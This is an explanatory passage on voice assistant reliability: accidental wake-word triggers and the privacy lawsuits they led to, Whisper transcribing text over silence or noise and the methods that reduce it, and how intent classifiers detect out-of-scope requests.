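False triggers occurred about once every three hours of material for "Alexa" and once every 35 hours for "Hey Siri". The other four speakers used Chinese or German wake words, so their counts of 0 to 15 on English material aren't comparable.

Most of these phrases merely sound like the wake word. Some of the others were probably rare in training, such as the name "Eddard", which triggered "Echo", and lines in a language invented for *Game of Thrones*. A car horn in *The Simpsons* set off "Alexa", although six hours of recorded environmental noise triggered nothing. Errors also depend on the language. In the same episodes of *Modern Family*, speakers mistook other sounds for "Computer" nine times in English and once in the German dub. The German phrase "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday") was easily confused with "Amazon".

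Around three quarters of the triggers on Amazon and Google speakers worked in at least four of the ten replays, while those on Apple and Microsoft speakers worked less consistently. Each replay slightly shifts the detector's windows of sound, so a phrase that scores close to the threshold can pass once and fail the next time. The counts are for software from 2019 and 2020, and Schönherr and colleagues warned that updates would change them.

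### A distance between words

To find confusable phrases without playing days of television, Schönherr and colleagues measured how far a phrase is from the wake word in phones, the individual sounds of speech:

$$L=\frac{s\,S+d\,D+i\,I}{N}.$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of phones substituted, deleted and inserted to turn the wake word into the candidate, and $N$ is the number of phones in the wake word. The best-fitting weights were $s=1.46$, $d=1.30$ and $i=0.24$, so a missing sound counts more than five times as much as an extra one.

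In the notation of a common pronouncing dictionary, "computer" is K-AH-M-P-Y-UW-T-ER and "commuter" is K-AH-M-Y-UW-T-ER. Deleting the P is enough, so

$$L=\frac{1.30}{8}\approx 0.16.$$

"Peter" (P-IY-T-ER) needs four deletions and a substitution, which gives $(4\times1.30+1.46)/8\approx0.83$. The full version also weights each phone separately, so some swaps add less to the total than others, but both calculations set those weights to 1. "Peter" still triggered the speaker, perhaps because the words before it supplied some of the missing sounds.

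Schönherr and colleagues had ten synthetic voices read 50,000 English words to smart speakers. They ranked the words by closeness to each wake word, using a formula that gave different edits different weights. Of the 100 words closest to "computer", 32 woke the speaker, compared with 17 when all edits had equal weight. For "Alexa" the figures were 24 and 9, but for "Cortana" the weights made the results slightly worse. These results somewhat overstate how well the formula works, because the researchers had first dropped 571 of the 826 triggers, which it couldn't explain under any choice of weights.

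Phrases that trigger a smart speaker when spoken by a synthetic voice often fail to trigger it when spoken by a person. For *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant*, Siegert (2021) collected 5,251 recordings of phrases previously found to be mistaken for Amazon's four wake words, spoken by 76 people, most of them not native speakers of English. Only 150 recordings, just under 3%, triggered an Echo Dot, though 54 of the 76 people triggered it at least once. Recordings with more variation in pitch were more likely to trigger the device.

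### Training on confusable phrases

Developers can also use such phrases as hard negatives in training. In *GraphemeAug*, a Google DeepMind study, Zhang, Partridge and colleagues (2025) misspelled "Hey Google" in thousands of ways ("Hey Poogle", "Rey Gougle"), had a speech synthesiser read the misspellings aloud, and replaced a tenth of the negative training examples with the recordings. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen genuine "Hey Google" above a randomly chosen negative example.

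| Confusable phrases added to training | Synthetic confusables | Real confusables | Ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.9% | 97.8% | 99.65% |
| misspellings with three edits | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.63% |
| real English phrases, chosen by hand | 91.7% | 99.0% | 99.57% |

Training on the misspellings barely hurt the detector's performance on ordinary speech and improved it on real phrases that people had recorded. The hand-picked list worked equally well on those recorded phrases, which were the same ones it contained, but it made the detector worse than before on the synthetic phrases. Variety seems to be the important factor, since training on 10,000 different misspellings worked much better than training on ten.

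When users choose their own wake words, developers can't collect recordings of confusable phrases in advance, but a language model can write such phrases. *LLM-Synth4KWS* (2025) used this approach and reduced a measure of error on pairs of similar phrases from 14.4% to 12.6%, a modest gain.

### The second check and the fingerprints

A sound that triggers the small detector on the device must also pass a larger one on the company's servers. Amazon added this second check in May 2017, and Schönherr and colleagues found that Apple, Google and Microsoft also used one. If the server finds no wake word, it signals the device to stop. Microsoft's server rejected all but 8 of 197 accidental triggers for "Cortana", but for many of the other wake words, the servers accepted about half. For example, "a letter" triggered both of Amazon's detectors, while "we like some privacy" triggered only the one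 on the device.

The second check limits the recording but can't prevent it, because the server has to receive audio before it can check it. By the time an Echo stopped, it had uploaded at least one to two seconds of audio, made up of the supposed wake word and about half a second before it. When the server also mistook the sound for the wake word, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more. On most speakers the indicator light showed that audio was being uploaded, but Xiaomi's speaker seemed to upload near misses with its light off.

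Advertisements pose a different problem because they often contain the real wake word, which a better detector would still pick up. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* describes a Burger King commercial with a question for Google's assistant about the Whopper, which made speakers in people's homes read out the Wikipedia entry. Amazon uses acoustic fingerprinting, which compares the sound with a list of known recordings before any audio is sent. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined held 50 fingerprints, mostly of Amazon's own commercials, and received about 40 new ones a week, while the servers held a larger set. For live television, Amazon looks for a sudden peak in activations with the same fingerprint and tells the devices to stop.

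Fingerprints don't prevent false activations when a person in the room says something that sounds like "Alexa". The Echo also sometimes reported a match with a commercial that wasn't on its list. It periodically uploaded its matches, which Schönherr and colleagues considered a separate privacy risk because the data could reveal what a household watches.

### The message an Echo sent in 2018

In May 2018 a couple in Portland, Oregon, learned that their Echo had recorded them talking about hardwood floors and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees in Seattle. By Amazon's account, which WHYY quotes, the device misheard the conversation four times in a row:

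1. It took a word that sounded like "Alexa" for the wake word.
2. It took the talk that followed for a request to send a message.
3. It asked aloud to whom, and took more of the conversation for a name in the contact list.
4. It asked aloud whether that name was right, and took yet more of the conversation for "right".

The Echo did ask for confirmation, but that only helps people who know they are being asked. The couple had not noticed that it was listening, so it took whatever they said next as the reply to each question. The assistant was also probably listening for a name at the third step and a yes or no at the fourth, so their speech did not have to match those answers as closely as it would have to match an unprompted request.

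Amazon called the chain of events unlikely and promised to make it even less likely. But with enough devices, it can still happen regularly. Suppose that each of the three steps after a false activation goes wrong once in 1,000 times, independently of the others. Then one false activation in a billion results in a message being sent. Amazon had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa by 2019. If each of them woke by mistake once a day, a message would be sent about every ten days on average.

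### The lawsuits against Apple and Google

Most accidental recordings went only to the manufacturer, and two class actions in California concerned these recordings. The 2019 suit against Apple alleged that Siri had recorded private conversations after unintended activations and that Apple had shared them with third parties. A federal judge approved a $95 million settlement on September 4, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated that Apple could owe roughly $1.5 billion if it lost at trial (Fortune, 2025). Claimants received about $8.02 per device, for at most five devices, according to iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*.

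Google's users made similar allegations and also objected to advertisements they said were based on "false accepts" (Insurance Journal, 2026). A judge approved a $68 million settlement on October 13, 2026, after about 1.49 million people filed claims (Rijo, 2026, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*). Once the court enters its judgment, people who bought a device can expect roughly $18 to $56, and people whose conversations the assistant recorded by mistake can expect about $2 to $10. Both companies deny wrongdoing, and because both settled, no trial decided whether recording someone after a false activation breaks wiretap law.

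### Detecting whether speech is meant for the device

In Portland, the assistant needed to detect that nobody was talking to it. Device-directed speech detection is the task of deciding whether an utterance is addressed to the assistant, with or without a wake word, and it matters more when there is no wake word. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) studies a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people whose microphone opens when the user touches the screen or when the assistant starts a conversation. Of 3,030 different inputs that the assistant had failed to match confidently to an intent, 71% weren't meant for it. A simple classifier that used only the transcripts kept 90% of the genuine requests, and 81% of the inputs it kept were genuine.

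Recognising whether speech is addressed to a device is harder than spotting a trigger phrase. In *SELMA*, Wagner, Churchill and colleagues (2025) trained a single speech model at Apple to do both. They measured its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine cases missed equals the share of other cases wrongly accepted. This was 0.12% for the trigger phrase and 7.78% for device-directed speech, compared with 0.33% and 10.00% for the best specialised model for each task. The model contains a language model with about 7 billion parameters, so it is too large to replace a 2-megabyte detector.

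Words alone don't always show whether someone is talking to a machine. "Do it again" could just as well be meant for a child. Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, therefore gave their detector a short memory of the preceding interaction. Using sound and a camera, it reached an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 0.95 with the memory and only 0.57 without it. The company that makes the system ran the test itself, on recordings chosen to include many ambiguous remarks, so the memory may help less in an ordinary living room.

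*Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes a system, built at Samsung, that learns from how users react to false activations. It checks each transcript before the assistant responds and suppresses the activation if its confidence that the activation was unintended reaches a threshold. If the user says "stop" or ignores a response, the system stores a description of the circumstances and consults it the next time. It also learns when a user repeats a request that it suppressed. Saraswat and colleagues tested the system on 1,309 unintended activations and, for clean audio, 100 genuine requests.

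| Threshold | Unintended activations stopped, without → with feedback | Clean requests wrongly suppressed, without → with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55% → 43% | 6% → 2% |
| 0.90 | 25% → 41% | 3% → 2% |
| 0.95 | 3% → 18% | 0% → 0% |

At a threshold of 0.85, the feedback made the system less likely to suppress activations. It let more unintended activations through, but it wrongly suppressed only 7% of genuine requests with noise or other problems, down from 21%. At 0.90, the feedback improved both figures, but the system still responded to 59% of the unintended activations. The test included some of the interactions that the system had learned from. On 180 separate cases, all of which the version without feedback had got wrong, the version with feedback got 46% wrong at 0.90.

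## A speech recogniser that writes sentences over silence

When a smart speaker wakes by mistake, it may send the speech recogniser audio that contains no speech. The correct transcript is then empty, but Whisper, the recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, often produces "Thank you" or "Thanks for watching" instead. Researchers also call this a hallucination, although here the test is whether anyone spoke the words, not whether they are true. The rest of a voice agent usually receives only the text, so it can't tell an invented sentence from a spoken one.

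### How Whisper works and what it learned from

Whisper has the common design in which an audio encoder feeds a text decoder, and it processes audio in 30-second windows. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes the decoder as a language model conditioned on audio. Audio without speech gives the decoder little information about what to write, so it produces text that was common in training.

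Certain phrases were very common in the training data. Radford and colleagues took their recordings and transcripts from the internet, where captions often include words that nobody says, such as a credit for the subtitles. They also trained on windows without speech, but used only a fraction of them. Suppose that 1,000 windows contain only closing music, and that 900 have no caption while 100 have the caption "Thanks for watching". A developer who keeps all the captioned windows and one in ten of the blank ones is left with 100 sign-offs and 90 blanks. A model that learns these frequencies gives the sign-off a probability of 53%, and if it always picks the most likely output, it will write the sign-off every time.

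Early versions of Whisper also added speaker names that were plausible but almost always wrong, because many training transcripts included names. Radford and colleagues stopped this by briefly training the model on transcripts without speaker names, but they still listed "complete hallucination" among Whisper's limitations.

A recogniser without a text decoder is less prone to writing text when nobody is speaking. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short clips of city sounds such as air conditioners. Whisper wrote text for 99.97% of them. A recogniser without a text decoder, which used connectionist temporal classification to label slices of sound, did so for 13.52%. The two models also learned from different data, so the decoder may not account for the whole difference. But when Wang and colleagues switched off three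 of the 20 attention heads in Whisper's decoder (the parts that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one), Whisper's rate fell to 24.10%.

### Invented passages in interviews

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large outside test of Whisper. Koenecke and colleagues used 13,140 recordings, each about a sentence long, from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and with a control group. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran each recording through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, and looked for transcripts that differed between runs and contained more words than the speaker had said. When one person said "pick the bread and peanut butter", one run added an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the other added a line about dipping sticks in egg wash.

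The recogniser invented text in at least one run for 187 recordings (1.4%), and about 1% of all transcripts contained invented text. Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of those transcripts as harmful. Some included invented violence or sexual innuendo. For example, one added a "terror knife" and several killings to a harmless story about a boy and an umbrella. Others contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, imitated a video presenter, or directed the reader to a website. The true rate of invention was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

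The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses are a likely reason, since on average 41% of an aphasia recording contained no voice, compared with 15% of a control recording. Koenecke and colleagues fitted a regression that allowed for age, education and several other factors, in which the coefficient for the voiceless share was 0.951. Going from 15% to 41% therefore multiplies the odds of an invention by

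$$e^{0.951\times(0.41-0.15)}\approx 1.28.$$

The observed rates differ by a factor of about 1.4, so pauses may explain much of the gap without explaining all of it.

When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings again in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it invented text for only 12 of them. Whisper had done so in 83% of the earlier runs on these recordings, so chance can't explain the drop. Recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced nothing comparable on the same recordings. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time, but this was too strong. They had chosen the recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison would miss any recording on which only another company's recogniser failed.

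### Noise, music and silence

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips without speech, which contained noise, silence or everyday sounds. The model wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them. Ten phrases made up more than half of this output, with "thank you" accounting for a quarter and "thanks for watching" for a tenth.

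The length of a clip mattered more than the kind of sound. Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 recordings to different lengths, and Whisper produced text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. Changing the length of a sound usually changed the text. When they added only silence before or after clearly spoken sentences, 17% of the transcripts contained a stock phrase or a repeating loop, not much less than the 21% with added noise.

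Published rates for the same model differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. Whisper's decoder estimates the probability that a window contains no speech. By default, the software discards a transcript only if this probability is above 60% and the average log-probability of the transcript's tokens is below −1, or about 37% per token. The software therefore keeps an invented sentence that the decoder writes with high confidence, even if the no-speech probability is high. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) applied both conditions. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) discarded every transcript with a no-speech probability above 60%, regardless of its tokens' log-probability. The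 table compares results for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K.

| Study | What counted as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | any output at all | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | output that passed Whisper's two-part rule | 95.98% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | output with a no-speech probability of 60% or less | 76.08% |

Whether a lone full stop counts can matter even more, as tests on room tone show.

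### Learning to stay silent without losing real speech

A recogniser that never wrote anything would get a perfect score on all of these tests. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, therefore measured both how often a model invents text and how often it transcribes the same kind of text when it is spoken. The speechless clips comprised 42 of room tone, 600 of music and 1,168 of other sounds whose labels rule out voices. For the spoken test, speech synthesisers read out phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", in 6,267 clips covering 83 languages. The middle three columns of the table give the share of clips for which a model wrote words.

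| Model | Room tone | Music | Other sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| Whisper turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malay version of large-v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Malay version of turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

If any output counts as a failure, even just a full stop, all three OpenAI models fail on every clip without speech. This counting rule alone raises large-v3's failure rate on room tone from 61.9% to 100%.

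The Malay versions come from the developer Mesolitica, which had added audio without speech to its training data. Its turbo model had a rate of only 9.3% on other sounds, but it also recovered just 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for the turbo model it came from and 69.8% for large-v3. In a separate test on repeated words, it wrote nothing for 58% of the clips. Zolkepli concludes that it had learned to write less, rather than to detect whether anyone was speaking.

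This comparison is inconclusive because Mesolitica's training also specialised the models in Malay, and both became much worse at most other languages. The Malay version of large-v2 recovered even fewer phrases, although it still wrote words for 76% of the other sounds. Wang and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. When they trained Whisper's whole decoder only on noise with empty transcripts, it wrote text for just 0.01% of the city sounds, but its word error rate on read English rose to 100%. When they trained only the three problematic attention heads, the model wrote text for 15.51% of the city sounds and lost almost no accuracy on read English. They didn't test whether this model still recognised short phrases like "thank you".

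Zolkepli then ran a controlled experiment on large-v3 with 33 training configurations, which differed in how many of the model's weights they changed and how fast. Each configuration produced two models. One was trained on 36,183 clips, of which 77% had an empty transcript and most of the rest were Malay speech. The other was trained on the same clips plus 22,845 in which synthetic voices spoke the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so its training data showed when to transcribe those phrases as well as when to leave them out.

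Adding the spoken phrases improved recovery in 32 of the 33 pairs, typically by about 19 percentage points. It also reduced invented text in 31 pairs, typically by about 12 points. The test for invented text used 4,421 real recordings in which a speech detector found no voice. Without the spoken phrases, every model recovered fewer phrases than the original Whisper, and most still produced text for more than 90% of those recordings.

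The next table shows the pair that includes the model Zolkepli considers best. Character error rate is calculated like word error rate, but on characters instead of words, so it also works for languages written without spaces.

| Measure | Original large-v3 | Trained without spoken phrases | Trained with spoken phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words written over speechless recordings | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
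| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, read English | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Character error rate, mean of 58 languages | 30.5% | 68.0% | 39.8% |

The best model also wrote words over only one of the 42 room-tone clips, compared with 26 for the original. It beats the original on both measures that Zolkepli set out to improve. But it is also one of the two exceptions in which adding the spoken phrases increased invented text, from 15.0% to 47.8%. The phrases did improve recognition of real speech here, since the model without them had missed almost half of the phrases.

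The best model still writes words over nearly half of the speechless recordings, but Zolkepli had collected these recordings because Whisper failed on them. All 66 trained models also did worse than the original across the 58 languages. The gain in phrase recovery may be smaller with human voices, because the test phrases came from the same synthesisers as the training phrases. None of the tests used telephone-quality audio, which a courier's automated phone line would receive.

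### Filters around the recogniser

Most developers will not retrain Whisper. A common alternative is voice activity detection, in which a separate, usually much smaller model finds the stretches of audio that contain speech and passes only those to the recogniser. Barański and colleagues tested this on spoken sentences with noise before or after them. Whisper alone had a word error rate of 104.8%, because it added more words than the speakers had said. The rate fell to 8.0% with a detector called Silero, but only to 68.3% with WebRTC's older detector. Even Silero makes many mistakes on difficult sounds. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 61% for it on a set of environmental clips, which would let up to four in ten clips reach the recogniser.

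Developers can also adjust the thresholds in Whisper's software. Lowering the no-speech threshold makes it discard more transcripts, but the result depends on the model. For the medium-sized Whisper, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 reduced invented text from 29.5% to 13.1%, while the share of real speech rejected rose only from 0.14% to 0.80%. For large-v3, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 hardly helped. Another setting skips long silences, and in Barański and colleagues' test it reduced the word error rate from 104.8% to 39.8%. These settings are part of OpenAI's software, not the model. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program many companies use to run models, doesn't offer them.

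A phrase list filters the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues removed repeating loops, then deleted every phrase that Whisper had often produced over noise and that was rare in ordinary English. This gave a word error rate of 17.1%, and combining it with Silero gave 6.5%, the best result in their comparison. The rule does not delete "thank you", the most common invented phrase, because people say it too often. Zolkepli's much longer list of 40,891 phrases exactly matched 54% of large-v3's output for recordings without speech, but it also matched around a fifth of the output for clips with speech. A list is therefore safest when another method has already established that a recording contains no speech.

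### Removing a direction from the decoder's states

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's method changes the numbers inside the decoder while it runs, and leaves the model's weights as they are. It works as follows:

1. Play Whisper clips without speech, and record the decoder's internal vectors at one layer.
2. Separate the clips for which it wrote text from those for which it correctly wrote nothing.
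3. Pair the vectors from the two groups, subtract one from the other, and find the few directions that account for most of the differences.
4. For each new recording, remove the part of the decoder's vector that lies along those directions.

If the rows of $B$ are the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the vector $h$ becomes

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(hB^{\top})B,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much to remove. With a single direction $(1,0)$ and $\alpha=1$, for instance, the vector $(3,4)$ becomes $(0,4)$. Large-v3 needed only four directions, in a space of 1,280 dimensions. Removing them raises the no-speech probability for sounds without speech, so that the usual threshold of 60% discards more of the inventions.

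It also makes Whisper reject some real speech. A gated version reduces this problem by removing the directions only if the unmodified model gives a no-speech probability of at least 5%. The table compares the options for large-v3. The first results column is an average over three collections of sounds, and the other two are for clearly read English.

| Method | Invented text | Word error rate | Speech rejected |
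|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with its no-speech threshold at 0.6 | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Threshold lowered to 0.5 | 46.0% | 4.15% | 0.08% |
| Voice activity detection (WhisperX) | 5.2% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Directions removed, gated | 4.1% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| Directions removed from every input | 0.9% | 12.95% | 10.50% |

On these figures, voice activity detection is the better choice for most voice agents. The gated method invents text slightly less often, but it discards nearly 3% of clear speech, and users have to repeat any request it drops. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping uncertain passages for a second transcription or a human check, which suits medical dictation better than live conversation.

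Aparin and colleagues intervened in the encoder instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into a few active features, and shifted the ten features that best predicted inventions. Under their two-part rule, large-v3's rate fell from 86.88% to 27.33% across their speechless test clips. But the character error rate on one Chinese test set rose from 9% to 60%, probably in part because the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech. Their results suggest that the encoder's vectors contain signs of a coming invention. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) found such signs in the decoder too, where they gave better warning than any text-only check.

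### Models that learn from Whisper, and newer recognisers

Developers also run Whisper on recordings that have no transcripts, filter the results, and train other recognisers on what remains. Distil-Whisper, Kotoba-Whisper and two recent models from Nvidia were all trained partly on such data. Zolkepli argues that these models inherit Whisper's fault even though the filters remove the sentences it invented. Discarding a clip of music with the transcript "thank you for watching" removes a bad example, but doesn't add the same clip with an empty transcript. The new model then has almost no examples of when to write nothing.

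The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli didn't test any of these models. Wang and colleagues note that Distil-Whisper was less prone to inventing text than Whisper on long recordings, and Nvidia included audio without speech in the training data for one of its models. *HALAS* (2026), a human-labelled collection of recognisers' errors, reports strong similarities between the text that different models invent. Inheritance could explain this, but so could training on similar internet captions.

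Newer recognisers often use a full language model as the decoder, and they have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four of them, which wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise clips. Its own model, which learned to estimate how uncertain the sound was, did so for 4.5%. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces such inventions to attention layers that give too much weight to text and too little to audio. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this at each step by choosing the token that best fits the sound from those to which the model assigns a high probability. This removed 39% to 57% of the hallucinations detected in four recognisers.

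OpenAI has also improved its own models. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API* covers a December 2025 transcription model that OpenAI says hallucinated 89% less than the Whisper model it offers developers. The company's internal test used background noise and pauses of varying length. A reduction of that size would cut a 40% rate to about 4%. In July 2026 OpenAI published a guide for moving from Whisper to its successors. But Whisper's weights are free to download, and Zolkepli counted about 4.6 million downloads of large-v3 a month.

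## Requests that sound supported but are not

Even with a perfect transcript, an assistant can take the wrong action if none of its supported intents covers the user's request. Suppose a bank's assistant can pay a bill but can't freeze an account. If a customer asks it to freeze one, it should say that it can't. But softmax divides all the probability among the supported intents, so the developer has to add a way to reject other requests.

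### The CLINC150 dataset

Most early datasets for intent classification were built on the assumption that every request fits some label. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, introduced CLINC150 to test what happens when a request fits none. It contains 22,500 requests for 150 intents in ten domains, including banking, travel and cooking, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests. Crowd workers wrote all of them. For example, "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" matches an intent, but "create a contact labeled mom" doesn't. Out-of-scope requests were hard to collect because, even when asked for them, workers wrote requests that matched one of the 150 intents about 31% of the time.

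Larson and colleagues compared three ways to reject a request:

- an extra class, which adds a 151st label and trains it on out-of-scope examples;
- a confidence threshold, which rejects a request if the top probability is too low;
- a separate yes-or-no classifier, which decides whether a request is in scope before another classifier picks the intent.

The table shows the results for BERT, a text encoder pretrained to fill in missing words. BERT was the most accurate of their classifiers on supported requests.

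| Method | Out-of-scope training examples | Supported requests classified correctly | Out-of-scope requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Confidence threshold | none | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Yes-or-no classifier, trained on only 1,000 supported requests | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Yes-or-no classifier, with Wikipedia sentences added | 250 and 14,750 sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

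With the extra class and 100 out-of-scope examples, BERT classified 96.9% of supported requests correctly but assigned about 60% of out-of-scope requests to a supported intent. A developer who tested only supported requests would have missed the second result. Adding another 150 real out-of-scope examples helped far more than adding thousands of Wikipedia sentences, presumably because encyclopedia sentences look nothing like requests. The chatbot platform Rasa had the highest recall (the share of out-of-scope requests caught) in the study, at 66.0%, and classified 90.9% of supported requests correctly.

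### Near and far requests

CLINC150's out-of-scope requests are fairly easy for an assistant with a narrow purpose. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of them and found that only four had anything to do with banking and none with credit cards. To get harder ones, they removed five of CLINC150's 15 banking intents, choosing ones that resembled the rest, such as asking when a bill is due or freezing an account. Requests for those five counted as unsupported, while paying a bill and asking how much it came to were still supported. They also removed 27 of the 77 intents in Banking77, a collection of questions from bank customers.

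The next table gives results for RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, trained on ten examples per intent and used with a confidence threshold. "Far" requests are CLINC150's own out-of-scope requests, and "near" requests belong to the removed intents. Precision is the share of rejected requests that were unsupported.

| Supported intents | Unsupported requests | Supported requests classified correctly | Unsupported requests caught | Precision of rejections |
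|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 banking | far | 89.2% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| CLINC150 banking | near | 76.6% | 86.4% | 72.7% |
| Banking77 | far | 70.3% | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Banking77 | near | 59.7% | 79.1% | 55.8% |

Near requests increased both kinds of error. For the CLINC150 banking intents, part of the drop in precision is because the test had 1,000 far requests and only 350 near ones. But the figures also imply that RoBERTa rejected roughly 23% of supported requests in the near test, compared with 9% in the far test. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the confidence scores, far requests mostly scored lower than supported ones, while the scores of near and supported requests were mixed together. Any threshold strict enough to stop the near requests therefore also stops many supported ones.

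Zhang and colleagues tested whether shared keywords, such as "bill" in requests about a bill's due date and requests about its amount, explain these errors. They took the pairs of intents that a fully trained RoBERTa confused most and masked the five words that each pair shared most often. Most of the confusion remained. One masked request from the unsupported due-date intent read "i [mask] to [mask] what day i [mask] to [mask] my water [mask]". RoBERTa still labelled it a bill-balance request with a confidence of 0.84, although "what day" pointed to a due date. It also labelled a request to improve a credit score as a request to change a credit limit, with a confidence of 0.86, after masking had removed almost everything except the wish to make something better.

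Masking a few shared words didn't solve the problem, but those words may still have contributed to it. "Water" itself suggests a bill, and the classifier had only ten banking intents to choose from. RoBERTa's pretraining included masked words, but its later training on the banking intents did not, so the masked requests also differed from those later training examples.

### Hard negatives written by a language model

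A request can also share words with an intent but not its topic. *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification* (Li, Larson and Leach, 2024) gives the example "How do I balance on the river bank?", which a banking assistant might answer with an account balance.

Researchers used ChatGPT to generate hard negatives, which are questions that share words with a supported intent but don't belong to it. For each intent, a program found the five most frequent content words. It gave ChatGPT two of them at a time, along with five real requests, and prompted it to write questions that contained both words but were unrelated to the intent. ChatGPT then checked each question against that intent and all the others in the dataset, and the researchers reviewed what was left. After this filtering, 3,732 of the 11,080 questions remained. The words "find" and "locate",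 which are common in requests to find a phone, produced "how do i find and locate a lost pet". An intent for setting alarms produced "what are some tips to wake up refreshed tomorrow".

Li and colleagues trained BERT only on supported requests and set the threshold so that the model accepted 95% of them. The table shows the share of unsupported requests that the model also accepted.

| Dataset | Ordinary out-of-scope requests accepted | Hard negatives accepted |
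|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 12.1% | 32.6% |
| Banking77 | 20.5% | 63.9% |
| Snips (voice commands) | 22.3% | 40.0% |
| ATIS (air travel) | 17.9% | 24.5% |
| HWU64 (home assistant) | 39.2% | 46.2% |

The gap is widest for Banking77, whose intents differ in fine details. A person would spot most of these hard negatives at once, since a lost pet is clearly not a phone. Near requests like those Zhang and colleagues tested are harder to spot, because they share the topic as well as many of the words. The courier customer's question about the cost of sending a package to fifteen Oak Street also shares both.

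### Choosing a threshold

The simplest detector accepts a request if

$$\max_k p_k(x)\ge\tau,$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the softmax probability of intent $k$ and $\tau$ is the threshold. It assumes that an unsupported request spreads its probability over several intents. That is often true of far requests. A near request may have all the features of a single intent, and then its top probability is as high as that of a genuine one.

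Suppose the courier's assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 are supported, 50 are far and 50 are near. The invented counts below show what might happen at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Supported requests rejected | Far requests accepted | Near requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 15 | 45 |
| 80% | 45 | 5 | 32 |
| 95% | 180 | 1 | 15 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% prevents 23 false acceptances but adds 36 false rejections, or about 1.6 for each false acceptance prevented. Raising it from 80% to 95% prevents another 21 but adds 135 false rejections, or about 6.4 for each. The second increase is therefore worth making only if a wrong action is more than six times as bad as a needless rejection, which may be true for a courier order. Larson and colleagues argue that false acceptances are generally worse because they produce a completely wrong response, while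 a rejected user can try again. At 95%, the assistant still accepts 30% of the near requests.

### Other scores and what they assume

Softmax discards some information that a detector could use. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) give the same probabilities, although the second set is higher throughout. The energy score keeps the overall level:

$$S(x)=T\log\sum_{k}e^{f_k(x)/T},$$

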